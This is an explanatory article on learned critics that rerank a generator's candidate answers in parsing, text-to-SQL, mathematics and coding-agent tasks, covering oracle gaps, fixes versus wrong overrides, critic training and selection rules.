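# Learned critics that rerank a generator's candidate outputs: which errors they correct and when they override correct answers

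## Generating several answers and choosing one

A generative model can produce several answers to the same question, and the one it rates most probable is not always the best. Some systems therefore add a critic, a separately trained model that scores the generator's candidate answers, and return the candidate with the highest score. Papers also call the critic a verifier, reranker, ranker or reward model. Researchers have used critics to analyse the grammar of sentences, turn questions into database queries and solve mathematics problems.

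Before a database can answer a question in English, a program called a semantic parser has to translate it into a logical form, which is a formal query in a language such as SQL or lambda calculus. In *Improving Semantic Parsing with Neural Generator-Reranker Architecture*, Inan, Tomar and Pan (2019) ran a neural parser on the question "housing that is cheaper than 123 sesame street". Its first choice was a well-formed query for housing units smaller than 123 Sesame Street, which compared size instead of price. The parser had ranked the correct query, which compared monthly rent, lower on its list, and the critic gave that query the highest score.

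The generator builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the question and the tokens before it. The critic receives the question together with a finished candidate, so Inan and colleagues expected it to catch some of the errors that arise during left-to-right generation. Their critic was BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, which they trained further to output a score between 0 and 1 for how well two sentences match. For the housing data, a template first turned each logical form into stilted English, so the critic was in effect comparing two English sentences.

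### Where the candidates come from

The set of answers that the generator produces for one question is the candidate pool. Beam search is one way to fill it. With a beam of ten, the generator keeps ten partial outputs at every step, extends each of them with the possible next tokens, and retains the ten extensions with the highest total probability. At the end it has up to ten different candidates in order of probability. They may differ in a single symbol, such as "less than" where another has "at most". (Greedy decoding is the one-candidate version: it takes the most probable token at each step and never looks back.)

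Repeated sampling generates each candidate from scratch, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often improbable tokens are drawn. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7.

Sometimes most of the samples are repeats. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write SQL, found an average of only 3.37 distinct queries among 16 samples. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five answers per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In 87.54% of the pools, all five answers gave the same option letter, so no critic could change the result by choosing among them.

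The top prediction is the answer the system would return without a critic. With beam search, this is the most probable output. With repeated sampling, it may be a greedy output, the first sample, or the answer that most samples agree on (the majority vote, also called self-consistency). A selector's measured gain depends on which of these is the baseline. On hard mathematics problems, one of Hu's selectors gained 6.00 percentage points over the first sample but 4.67 over the majority vote.

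### The procedure and the scorer

Best-of-n is a procedure that samples n candidates, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. It does not specify where the scores come from. They can come from an outcome verifier, which is a critic trained on labels that record whether a whole answer ended up correct.

In *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers for best-of-n, using the same 32 SQL candidates per question. They tested them on the 1,534-question development set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. A single answer from the generator was correct on 63.89% of questions, and a plain majority vote on 66.95%. Best-of-n reached 66.04% with a crude scorer that favours queries which run and return something, and 68.90% with an outcome verifier, so it beat majority voting only with the verifier.

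Another kind of scorer, the process verifier, learns from labels on each step of an answer, while an outcome verifier learns from labels on the whole answer. A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to assess candidates but not trained for the task. If a critic gives a yes-or-no verdict on each candidate, it can be described by its true accept rate, which is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false accept rate, which is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. A system may also use a gate, a rule that decides whether the critic may replace the top prediction.

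### How much a perfect choice would gain

Oracle accuracy, also called coverage or beam hit rate, is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate in the pool. It is the highest score any selector could reach by choosing from that pool. The oracle gap is the difference between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of the top prediction, and it is the reason to consider reranking.

Inan and colleagues measured the gap for two strong parsers of the time, Herzig and Berant's from 2017 and Shaw and colleagues' from 2019. They used three datasets: OVERNIGHT (questions in eight domains, including housing), GEO (US geography) and ATIS (flights).

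| Dataset | Parser | First choice correct (%) | Correct form in top 10 (%) | Correct form in top 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVERNIGHT | Herzig and Berant | 79.6 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| GEO | Shaw and colleagues | 92.5 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
| ATIS | Shaw and colleagues | 89.7 | 93.3 | 94.2 |

On OVERNIGHT, well over half of the parser's errors had the correct form somewhere in the top ten. On GEO and ATIS the share was a little over a third. The gaps deserve some caution. GEO has 280 test questions, so its 2.8 points come to about eight questions. And an earlier study of OVERNIGHT put its rate of incorrect labels at 17%, which is one reason Inan and colleagues doubted that a selector could close the whole gap on every dataset. (The generator they went on to rerank on OVERNIGHT was the newer design, which starts from 82.1%. With the critic it reached 83.7%.)

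The oracle gap varies widely across recent systems. Tritto and colleagues reported an oracle accuracy of 80.57% on BIRD, almost 17 points above the first choice. In *ReToolSQL*, accuracy was 73.66% for the greedy answer, 74.12% for the vote over 16 samples and about 77.2% for the oracle. Using the same generator on both benchmarks, Hu found a gap of 11.74 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 3.03 on GPQA-Diamond. A weaker generator's samples agreed with one another even more often on GPQA-Diamond, leaving only 0.67% of cases with anything to recover. The gap depends on the combination of task, generator and sampling settings, so it has to be measured separately for each system.

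Two common measures compare a selector with the oracle, and they can give very different impressions. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) expresses final accuracy as oracle accuracy times the selector's accuracy on questions where a correct candidate is present. For the outcome verifier on BIRD, the second factor is 68.90 / 80.57, or about 86%. Always returning the first candidate would score 63.89 / 80.57, or 79%, because most pools with a correct candidate already have one in first place. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) instead measures the share of the oracle gap that a selector recovers. By that measure, the same verifier recovers 5.01 of 16.68 points, or 30%.

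The second measure is more informative for a critic. The same care applies to *GRACE* (2026), a system for questions about data tables. Its selector picks a correct candidate in 86.3% of the cases where one exists, but its pools hold an average of 3.66 valid candidates, of which 2.32 are correct, so a random pick would often succeed too.

### Counting fixes and wrong overrides

Before the critic acts, each question is in one of three states. The top prediction may be right. It may be wrong while a correct candidate sits elsewhere in the pool, which makes it a recoverable error. Or the pool may contain no correct candidate, and then nothing the critic does can matter. What happens next depends on whether the critic changes the answer:

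| State before the critic acts | Critic keeps the top prediction | Critic changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction right | Still right | Wrong override, or neutral if the new answer is also right |
| Recoverable error | Still wrong | Fix, or neutral if the new answer is also wrong |
| No correct candidate | Still wrong | Neutral |

A fix is a change from a wrong top prediction to a correct candidate. A wrong override is a change from a correct top prediction to a wrong candidate. Neutral changes leave the score where it was, so

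change in accuracy = (fixes − wrong overrides) / number of questions.

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ten of the 20 errors are recoverable because a correct answer is among the candidates, and the other ten have no correct candidate, so oracle accuracy is 90%. The critic fixes six of the recoverable errors but wrongly overrides four of the 80 right answers. This leaves 80 + 6 − 4 = 82 right answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%.

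The critic in this example corrects 60% of the recoverable errors (six of 10) and replaces only 5% of the right answers with wrong ones (four of 80). Those four new errors still cancel two thirds of the gain, because right answers outnumber recoverable errors eight to one. If the critic replaced 7.5% of the right answers (six of 80), it would have no net benefit.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give the same identity but call fixes "rescues" and wrong overrides "regressions". They also write the change in accuracy as the share of questions on which the answer changes, times the difference between the share of those changes that are fixes and the share that are wrong overrides. If the critic above also made five neutral changes, it would change 15 answers, 40% of them fixes and about 27% wrong overrides, and 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.27) again gives two points.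 Separating the two factors helps show whether a disappointing result comes from a critic that rarely changes answers or from one that changes them often and badly.

The arithmetic of the toy example also applies to Hu's experiment, in which a prompted language model, rather than a trained critic, chose among five candidates. Over 2,888 attempts at programming problems, the judge made 199 fixes and 98 wrong overrides, a gain of 3.50 percentage points. Over 594 attempts at the science questions, it made five fixes and 15 wrong overrides, a loss of 1.68 points. It overrode correct answers at nearly the same rate on both tasks, 4.69% for programming and 5.30% for science. But the science pools held only 18 recoverable errors, so even fixing all of them would have gained only three answers net, or half a point, after the 15 wrong overrides.

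A net gain in accuracy can also hide the loss of many correct answers, which matters to anyone who depended on them. On the programming problems, using a different language model as judge corrected 175 wrong answers but replaced 118 correct ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 1.97 points. Selection by automatically generated tests gained 2.70 points by correcting 80 wrong answers and losing only two correct ones.

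This all assumes that the system must return an answer from the pool. A method that writes a new answer, which Hu calls repair, can exceed the oracle accuracy of the original pool. That limit matters in practice. Ma and Zhang took 16 samples from each of three models on competition mathematics and found that the correct answer was present in only 43% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong.

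### From parse trees to mathematics

Reranking is older than neural generators. In 2005 Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, applied it to parsers that draw the grammatical tree of a sentence, using models that Collins had introduced in 2000. Their problem was one of engineering. The base parser built a tree as a sequence of decisions, and adding a new kind of evidence meant redesigning that sequence. A second model that looked only at finished trees could use any property of a tree whatever. Theirs scored each candidate by

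F(x) = a₀L(x) + a₁h₁(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x),

where L(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the base parser gave the tree x, each h is 1 or 0 according to whether the tree has some property, and the a's are learned weights. With some 500,000 such properties on offer, the F-measure (a score that gives partial credit for partly correct trees) rose from 88.2% to 89.75%. The base parser's own ranking stayed in the formula as the term L(x), whereas the critic for the housing question ranked candidates by its similarity score alone.

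Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, measured how much reranking could improve their parser's output. The parser's first choices scored 89.7, and picking the best of its top 50 trees for each sentence would have scored 96.8. The reranker scored 91.0, closing less than a fifth of that gap.

Later rerankers scored candidates with neural networks. *Neural Reranking for Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reranked ten candidate labellings of the names in a sentence. The baseline scored 88.15, while always picking the best of the ten would give 97.13 and always picking the worst would give 39.08. A longer list raises the best possible score and lowers the worst, so reranking can improve or worsen the result by more. The quality of the candidates also mattered in *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking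 Effects* (2017), where the same neural scorer reached 93.66 with candidates from a stronger parser and 92.79 with those from a weaker one.

Older semantic parsers enumerated candidate queries and scored them in a separate step. Neural parsers combined the two steps in one network, and Inan and colleagues separated them again. *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog* (2019) also reranked a neural parser's output, using a language model, and found that using the language model's score directly worked best when only the top two candidates were considered. For text-to-SQL, *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) found that picking the best of 15 candidates would improve on its largest parser's first choice by 8 to 11 points.

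Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to free-form reasoning in 2021, using a verifier to score 100 candidate solutions, written out in English, for each grade-school mathematics problem. With a verifier, a six-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. The verifier's training labels recorded only whether a solution reached the correct final number, so a solution that reached it by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

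## How a critic is trained

To train a critic, researchers first train the generator on questions with known answers, then run it on the same questions to collect several candidates for each. They label each candidate correct or wrong and train the critic, a separate model, to predict the label from the question and the candidate. On new questions, the critic's prediction for each candidate serves as that candidate's score.

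Labeling a critic's training data can take little human effort. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, their dataset of grade-school mathematics. They labeled the resulting 750,000 or so solutions automatically, using only the final number in each.

### The loss function

Take one training example, with question x, candidate y and label c, where c is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The critic has adjustable parameters θ. It computes an unbounded number z from x and y, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a value between 0 and 1. This value, r_θ(x, y), is the critic's estimate of the probability that y is correct. The binary cross-entropy loss for the example is

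loss = −[c log r_θ(x, y) + (1 − c) log(1 − r_θ(x, y))].

Only one of the two terms is ever active, because c is either 1 or 0. If the critic gives 0.9 to a correct candidate, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The same score for a wrong candidate costs −log 0.1, about 2.3, and a score of 0.999 would cost 6.9. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence. (Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between score and label instead, which never exceeds 1. They found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

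The mix of correct and wrong examples affects the scores too. A critic trained mostly on failures can lower its average loss by scoring everything low. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) always used equal numbers of each. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio for a critic of coding agents, systems in which a language model edits a software project and runs commands to resolve a reported issue. Going from two successful runs per failed run to one success per eight failures raised the calibration error, the mismatch between the scores and the actual success rates, from 0.080 to 0.349. The share of issues resolved by the critic's chosen runs fell much less, from 62.0% to 60.2%. With a stronger generator, one success per four failures did slightly better than two successes per failure. Scores that are all too low may do little harm, because choosing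 a candidate depends only on the order of the scores.

### Three designs

Inan and colleagues (2019) trained a critic for logical forms, and Kelkar, Relan and colleagues (2020) trained one for text-to-SQL in *Bertrand-DR*. Both critics were versions of BERT that reranked candidates from beam search. Cobbe and colleagues' critic scored sampled solutions in English and was a copy of the generator with further training.

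| | Inan and colleagues | Kelkar and colleagues | Cobbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic reads | Question and candidate, sometimes rewritten in English | Question and SQL query | Problem and solution |
| Correct examples | The reference logical form | Candidates that match the reference query | Solutions with the right final number |
| Wrong examples | Wrong beam candidates, and pairs of candidates | All other beam candidates | Solutions with a wrong final number |
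| Candidates per training question | 25 on GEO and ATIS | 40 for one generator, 10 for another | 100 |
| Starting model | BERT-large, usually after paraphrase training | BERT-base | The generator |

Inan and colleagues' critic compares two sentences, so a training example need not include the question. They paired candidates from the same beam and labelled each pair 0, for "not equivalent". A beam of 25 contains 300 such pairs. Many differ in a single phrase, such as "at least" instead of "larger than", so they train the critic on small differences.

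Because the task was framed as comparing sentences, the critic could train on paraphrase data before it trained on logical forms. This data consisted of more than 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, each labeled as paraphrases or not, and it raised accuracy on OVERNIGHT by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The wording of the candidates mattered more. The best accuracy was 82.8% with raw logical forms, 83.2% when the entities in them had plain English names, and 83.7% with whole sentences generated from a template.

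Kelkar and colleagues left the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, out of the critic's input. Adding it lowered accuracy on both easy and hard questions, even though a critic would seem to need the schema to check whether a query uses the right tables and columns. They suspect that the critic works largely by matching words in the question to words in the query, and that the schema interferes with this matching. The template result fits this explanation, since that critic also did better the more a candidate resembled an English question.

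Kelkar and colleagues trained critics for two generators on Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark, with very unequal results. For the GNN parser, they trained the critic on beams of 40, and accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. The oracle accuracy was 62.3%, so the critic achieved 60% of the possible gain. For EditSQL, hardware limits restricted them to training beams of 10. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 58.5%, only 4% of the possible gain, since the oracle accuracy was 78.7%. They attribute the difference to the smaller training set. That may be right, but EditSQL was also the stronger parser, and nobody tested the explanation by training its critic on larger beams.

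### Why the wrong examples come from the generator

A critic should be trained on hard negatives, which are wrong examples that are hard to tell from right ones. If the wrong examples paired a question about housing with a query about flights, the critic could reject them all by checking the topic. The candidates it will later have to rank are about the right topic and often differ in one comparison or one column. The generator's own errors are also this similar to correct answers, so they can serve as hard negatives.

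The critic is trained on solutions sampled from the generator, but the generator has already trained on the same questions, and with enough training it would reproduce the reference answers. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter generator for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and evaluated it on test problems. The accuracy of a single answer kept improving for most of that time, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then declined, because the generator had become overconfident and its samples too similar. They therefore stopped after two epochs. This made single answers less accurate but the samples more varied, which helps both when training the critic and when using it.

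Candidates from a single generator reflect its level of skill, even when they are varied. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected training examples in three rounds, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each. After every round, they added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and trained a new generator from the pretrained model. The critic's training set kept both correct and wrong solutions from all rounds, and the critic learned from pairs of one correct and one wrong solution instead of from single labels. Better generators make subtler mistakes, so the later rounds supplied wrong solutions that were harder to detect. The method scored 4 to 17 percentage points above earlier ones on mathematics and programming problems, but it improved both the generator and the critic, so those figures do not isolate the effect of the harder examples.

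A critic seems to learn about as well from another capable model's runs as from those of the generator it will serve. Shum and colleagues trained critics on runs by the same Qwen coding model that served as the generator, on runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture. Each critic then chose among 32 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With the smaller Qwen generator, the chosen runs resolved 58.6%, 58.2% and 59.6% of the issues respectively. With the larger one, they resolved 71.0%, 70.6% and 70.2%. One percentage point is five issues, so these differences are too small to show which training data is best.

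The amount of training data had a clearer effect. As the number of candidates grew, critics that Shum and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 runs generally chose better, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. Cobbe and colleagues also found no benefit from verifiers trained on small datasets. They think a critic trained on few problems memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise sound reasoning.

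### Scoring every token

A solution-level critic makes one prediction after reading the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues used a token-level critic by default, which makes a prediction after every token. Every prediction has the same target, which is whether the finished solution reaches the right answer, so a correct solution of 150 tokens provides 150 training targets of 1. The token-level critic is still an outcome verifier because individual steps have no labels of their own.

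Predicting the outcome from the first few words is harder and noisier, and the token-level critic learned more slowly at first. It eventually overtook the solution-level critic and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level critic had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions make the critic judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, brought the solution-level critic up to a similar level, so much of the advantage of token-level scoring probably came from reducing overfitting.

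Cobbe and colleagues also kept training the critic to predict the text of solutions, as a generator does. The critic's score is the network's output for one reserved token, shifted and scaled by two extra parameters, so the other outputs can still predict words. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the verification loss and the language-modelling loss, with equal amounts of data for each. Adding the language-modelling loss improved accuracy, which they attribute to the critic learning more about the kind of text it scores. Starting the critic from the generator rather than the original pretrained model also helped slightly.

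In one comparison, a large generator with a small critic did much better than a small generator with a large critic. This led the researchers to suspect that the critic often relies on fairly coarse clues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

### When the labels are wrong

Final-answer labels can mark a wrong solution as correct, as when two mistakes cancel out. Labels for queries can also mark a correct query as wrong. Kelkar and colleagues label each candidate by whether it is the reference query. If the question asks for films made before 2005 and the reference has the condition year < 2005, a candidate with year <= 2004 returns the same films but can still get the label 0. Inan and colleagues' pairs carry the same risk, since two equivalent candidates from one beam are also labeled "not equivalent". Running the candidate and the reference and comparing their results avoids this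 problem, but a wrong query may happen to return the right rows on a particular database.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use as rewards in training. Similar checks supply the labels for training critics. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests, which run a program on prepared inputs, more often err by accepting wrong programs. Reference answers are also unreliable. One study found annotation errors in 62% of a text-to-SQL sample.

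Such rates look alarming, but a critic can tolerate some kinds of label error. Suppose a random share a of wrong candidates get the label "correct", and a random share b of correct candidates get the label "wrong". If a candidate's true probability of being correct is p, the probability that its label says "correct" is

a + (1 − a − b)p.

Gupta and Joshi give this relation for rewards, and the same arithmetic applies to labels. If a and b are both 10%, a candidate with p = 0.9 should score 0.82, and one with p = 0.2 should score 0.26. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order as long as a + b is less than 1. So with enough data, random errors need not change which candidate the critic picks.

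Labeling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If correct queries in an unusual style are regularly labeled 0, the critic will learn to reject that style. Ordinary testing may not reveal this, because the rule that labels the training data often labels the test set too, so the critic is scored as correct when it repeats the rule's mistakes.

Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning. The critic gave it a low score, even though it had trained only on final-answer labels, which would count the solution as correct. They picked their examples by hand, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

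### Critics that write out their reasoning

The critics described so far score a candidate without first writing out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error this can miss. A man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to one streaming service for $10 and two others that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution ignored the word "each", priced the pair at $8, and gave his savings as $42 instead of $34. A conventional critic gave this solution a score of 0.999. Zhang and colleagues' critic wrote out a step-by-step check, found that the pair costs $16, and gave a score of 0.0015.

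This critic is trained, like any language model, to continue a text. The text consists of the problem, the candidate, a written check and a final "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks.

Another language model wrote the checks used to train the critic. Keeping every check that reached the right verdict left many poor ones, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also showed the writing model a correct reference solution, which made errors easier to find, and left the reference out when they trained the critic. On GSM8K, using the critic to choose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%, more than a conventional critic achieved. This takes a lot of computation, since with 32 candidates and 32 checks of each, the critic writes 1,024 checks for one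 problem. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that a reasoning critic with four billion parameters reached up to 79.0% with best-of-n on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and beat the best earlier outcome verifier in its comparison.

Final-answer labels can teach a critic to give the right verdict, but they don't show where a solution goes wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried to supply that information without a stronger model. They used the same eight-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student, but included the reference solution only in the teacher's prompt. The student wrote its own critiques, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. They also rewarded correct verdicts.

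Wu and Raghunathan mainly tested the critic on repair, in which a generator rewrites its answer after each critique, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the generator solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped a little. Training the student to copy the teacher's critiques did not help, perhaps because the student got no practice continuing from its own sentences. The trained critic was also better than the untrained one at choosing among independent samples.

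A critic's written explanation can be wrong, and the critic may reject an answer by citing a flaw that doesn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs, reports that adding a second check on the critic's explanations greatly reduced these invented flaws. Wu and Raghunathan tried a version of this check with GPT-5.2 as the second checker and saw little effect on their repair results.

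### SWE-Critix

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) describes a critic for coding agents. Its training data came from a public collection of 258,000 runs by one coding model on 51,000 software issues, with unit-test results for every run. Hu and Chong dropped runs that were very long or contained no finished code change, and set aside a fifth of the issues for testing. Because they split the data by issue instead of by run, the critic never trained on another attempt at a test issue.

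For each remaining issue with both successful and failed runs, Hu and Chong picked one of each. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared the two and explained what the agent did in each run, what kinds of mistakes it made, and why it succeeded or failed. Comparing two attempts at the same issue should draw attention to what made the difference, whereas an explanation based on a single run may focus on harmless oddities. Hu and Chong then rewrote each explanation to fit a single run, because the finished critic is given only one run at a time.

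Training had two stages:

1. In fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters learned to reproduce the explanations and verdicts for 10,390 runs, about 9% of the training data.
2. In reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight responses to each of the remaining runs, without any explanations to copy. A response earned +1 if its verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 if it did not, and training made the better responses more likely.

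The first stage took about 15 hours on 128 processors, and the second took 533 hours on 128 processors of a newer type. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict receives the same reward whether its explanation is good or poor. A program counts as correct if it passes the unit tests, even if it is faulty.

On 43,445 test runs, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. Hu and Chong's counts also give the true and false accept rates:

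| Critic | Accuracy (%) | Successful runs accepted (%) | Failed runs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 65.6 | 67.3 | 37.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 85.2 | 35.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the model accepted successful and failed runs at the same rate, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart. Most of the runs it didn't accept got no usable verdict. After fine-tuning, the critic rejected far more runs, including a third of the successful ones. With reinforcement learning, it accepted most of those successful runs again, and the share of failed runs it accepted hardly changed.

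About 66% of the test runs were successful, so a critic that accepted every run would score 66% on accuracy, slightly more than the fine-tuned model. The final critic clearly beats that baseline overall, but on the runs from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of issues, it scored 62%, while accepting every run would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong did not test reinforcement learning without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the comparison of paired runs contributed.

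They also did not use the critic to choose among several runs of the same issue, so its selection accuracy is unknown. As a rough estimate, if half the runs on an issue succeed and the final critic's accept rates hold for that issue, a random pick from the accepted runs would succeed 70% of the time. But a critic's mistakes may cluster on certain issues, and good overall accuracy may come from telling easy issues from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same issue. Shum and colleagues found that two critics with nearly equal selection gains, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, differed widely in how well they separated successful from failed runs across all issues.

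SWE-RM, the critic from Shum and colleagues, is the closest comparison with selection results. It belongs to the same family of 30-billion-parameter Qwen models but writes no reasoning. It reads a run and outputs "yes" or "no", and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both. Choosing among 32 runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified, it raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% with one generator and from 67.0% to 74.6% with a stronger one, so a critic can evidently be useful without writing out its reasoning. However, it has to be able to read the whole run. When Shum and colleagues limited its input to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs, and the share resolved with the stronger generator was 67.4% instead of 74.6%.

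Coding critics can also learn from sources other than unit tests. The agent developer OpenHands (2026) trained one partly on code survival, or whether an agent's code stayed in use. On SWE-bench Verified issues where some of eight runs succeeded and others failed, the critic picked a successful run 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. The gain over all issues would be smaller, because the choice makes no difference when all eight runs succeed or all fail.

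*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) directly compares critics with and without written reasoning. Its four-billion-parameter critic scores an agent's proposed actions during a run instead of scoring finished runs. Without a critic, the agent resolved 75.47% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A critic that only gave scores raised this to 76.93%, and one that first wrote out its criteria raised it to 77.20%. The difference between the two critics is about one issue in 500, well within the reported spread of roughly 0.9 points either way. An untrained critic also reached 76.93%, but its total cost was 1.20 times that of the agent alone, compared with 1.05 times for the trained critic that only gave scores.

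## From scores to a choice: scoring candidates singly, in pairs and in groups

A system needs a rule for turning a critic's judgements into one answer. A pointwise critic scores each candidate separately, given the question. A pairwise critic compares two candidates and picks the better one, and a listwise critic ranks several at once. Groupwise selection groups candidates with equivalent answers, then chooses among the groups.

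### One candidate at a time

Most of the critics described so far are pointwise, meaning they score each candidate separately. Scoring 32 candidates takes 32 runs of the critic, which can happen in parallel. The order of the candidates doesn't affect their scores, because each run includes only one candidate.

Prompted judges are a partial exception. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when judges choose a score from a list in the prompt, some give different scores if the list is reordered. Averaging scores over about three random orders achieves most of the possible improvement in agreement with human ratings.

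The bigger problem is that a pointwise critic can give different scores to candidates that produce the same answer. *R³-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a question from the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, which asks how many non-carcinogenic molecules contain chlorine. The correct query returned 71 and scored −4.88 (higher is better). Two other queries counted chlorine atoms instead of molecules and both returned 201, but one scored −3.86 and the other −5.03, so the critic ranked one above the correct query and the other below it.

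Giving the two wrong queries a shared score would not have helped here, because their average, −4.44, is still better than the correct query's score. 201 would also have won a vote by two to one. Over all of BIRD's development questions, Han and colleagues raised accuracy only from 73.14% to 73.47% by giving each distinct result a single score.

### Adding the generator's own probability

The generator has already assigned a probability to each candidate, and a system can combine it with the critic's score. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, multiply the two. Their critic reads the question, the program and the result of running it, and estimates the probability that the program is correct. They then add up the products for all programs that return the same result. They illustrate the method with the question "How many students in the class are between 20 and 30 years old?":

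| Query | Result | Generator's probability | Critic's probability | Product | Total for this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the students' names | Names | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The generator alone would return the list of names. The two counting queries share a total of 0.35, and the system picks one of them at random. Ni and colleagues remove exact duplicates before this step, so a result's total rises when several different programs produce it, but not when the same program is repeated.

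Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms with equal weights. A more general rule for a candidate y and question x is

score = log r(x, y) + λ log P(y | x),

where r is the critic's probability, P is the generator's, and λ sets how much the generator's opinion counts. At λ = 0 the critic decides alone, and at λ = 1 the rule is the product in the table. As λ grows, the result approaches the generator's own ranking. In this example, and leaving out the adding-up step, λ would have to exceed about 6.7 before the list of names came first again. Collins and Koo's 2005 reranker for parse trees already had such a term, with a learned weight.

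P is a product over all the tokens in the output, so longer outputs tend to have lower probabilities. One remedy is to divide log P by the length. When Ni and colleagues ranked programs by probability alone, they used held-out data to decide whether to do this.

On the Spider text-to-SQL benchmark, the generator's greedy answer was correct for 75.3% of questions. Discarding programs that failed to run and taking the most probable of the rest gave 77.3%, and the full method gave 81.9%.

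### Two candidates side by side

Two similar queries may each look plausible alone, while a direct comparison draws attention to the one condition on which they differ. The standard model of such comparisons comes from Bradley and Terry (1952). It assumes that each candidate i has a hidden quality rᵢ and that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Equal qualities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

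The model can also be used to train a pointwise critic. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) trains a critic on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, minimising −log P(correct beats wrong) with the critic's scores in place of the r's. After training, the critic scores each program separately. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a question leaves it unchanged. Such a critic can therefore rank the answers to one question well even when its scores for different questions aren't reliably comparable.

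A pairwise critic compares candidates directly when choosing among them. The simplest rule is to compare every pair and return the candidate with the most wins. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight candidates and 496 for 32. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. In text-to-SQL, Han and colleagues skipped pairs whose queries returned the same result and needed an average of 138 comparisons for 32 candidates. That still took 1.68 seconds per question, compared with 0.26 for pointwise scoring.

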